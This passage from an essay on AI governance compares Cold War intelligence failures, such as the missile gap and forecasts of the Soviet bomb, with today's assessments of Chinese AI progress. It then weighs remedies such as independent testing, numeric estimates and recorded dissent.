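Many scholars doubt that we can learn much about AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on that history and collects the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do most AI development, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably.

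Lewis adds that AI is not a weapon, and that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. He sees the AI race as dozens of companies competing for revenue rather than two states stockpiling missiles. Graylin also describes China's developers as commercial rivals that compete with one another far more than they coordinate against the United States, though he accepts that Beijing can direct them when it thinks important interests are at stake.

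Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line. They add that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that the leader's progress speeds up the followers. For example, OpenAI kept the methods behind its first reasoning model secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's R1 soon followed. They concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where a newcomer needs huge investment and skills that nobody has written down.

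The leak they describe is a similarity between the cases, since Soviet physicists learned the same thing from Hiroshima. Their argument about the finish line is stronger. A first atomic test is a clear event, so a forecast of its date can be right or wrong. A forecast of when China will catch up can't be judged that way until someone specifies a test and a score. Gordin found a milder version of this problem in forecasts of the Soviet bomb.

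The US government built the atomic bomb itself and knew what it had. Because private companies develop American AI, the government now has to find out how good their unreleased models are, as well as China's, and it can be wrong about both.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts and warnings, and people can also learn from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. This seems right for the cases here, which concern how people judge a rival when they can see only part of its work. Habits such as counting what is easy to count do not depend on the technology, though the size and duration of the resulting errors do. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, whereas outside testers checked the claims about Kimi K3 in about a week.

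### Which remedies history supports

Independent evidence has the best record. Air samples proved that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections of nuclear sites tended to produce better intelligence estimates, because even inspections limited to declared sites make secret work harder to hide. The nearest equivalents in AI are government tests of released models and access for outside evaluators to unreleased ones. Analysts can still explain evidence away, as they did with the calcium from Bitterfeld.

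Historians disagree about who should hold the evidence. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton blames divided responsibility for the failure over the Soviet bomb and credits Groves's central control for the wartime success against Germany. Montgomery mainly recommends separating intelligence from policy, which Groves combined. The two views are compatible if one office gathers all the evidence and another decides what to do about it. CAISI only partly meets this standard because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls.

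Recording dissent takes little effort, but nobody can know in advance which dissenter to believe. The Army and Navy were right about Soviet missiles in 1961, when the Air Force was wrong, and the Air Force was right about China in 1962. A dissent is useful because it shows readers that the same evidence can support a different estimate, and they can then ask why. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that better assessment could have delayed the deployment of intercontinental missiles. That may be too hopeful, because McNamara's build-up went ahead even though there was no missile gap.

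Experiments strongly support giving estimates as numbers. *Value of Precision* (Zeckhauser et al., 2017) took 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and rounded their probabilities into the broader categories that phrases such as "likely" express. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Vague wording also protects the forecaster. In 1963 Richard Ewing, a State Department analyst, asked his superiors to cut what he called a "saving" paragraph from the estimate on China. The paragraph let the agencies predict that China would act rationally and still claim to have warned of the opposite. Some version of it survived, according to Burr.

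Numbers would also let governments track how accurate their estimates are. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, the CIA estimator Abbot Smith admits that he usually gives a vague and unconvincing answer when people ask how accurate the estimates have been. In *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, Friedman (2014) argues that regular scoring would help analysts improve and give them a career incentive to be accurate.

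Rival teams of analysts are a riskier remedy. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, reassess Soviet nuclear forces. Its report, excerpted in *From the Archive* (2025), found that the estimates of 1962 to 1975 had consistently underestimated the Soviet threat because analysts had misread Soviet motives. This criticism had some merit for the 1960s, but the organisers had deliberately picked members who already took a more pessimistic view of Soviet aims, which made the team likely to find an underestimate whether or not there was one.
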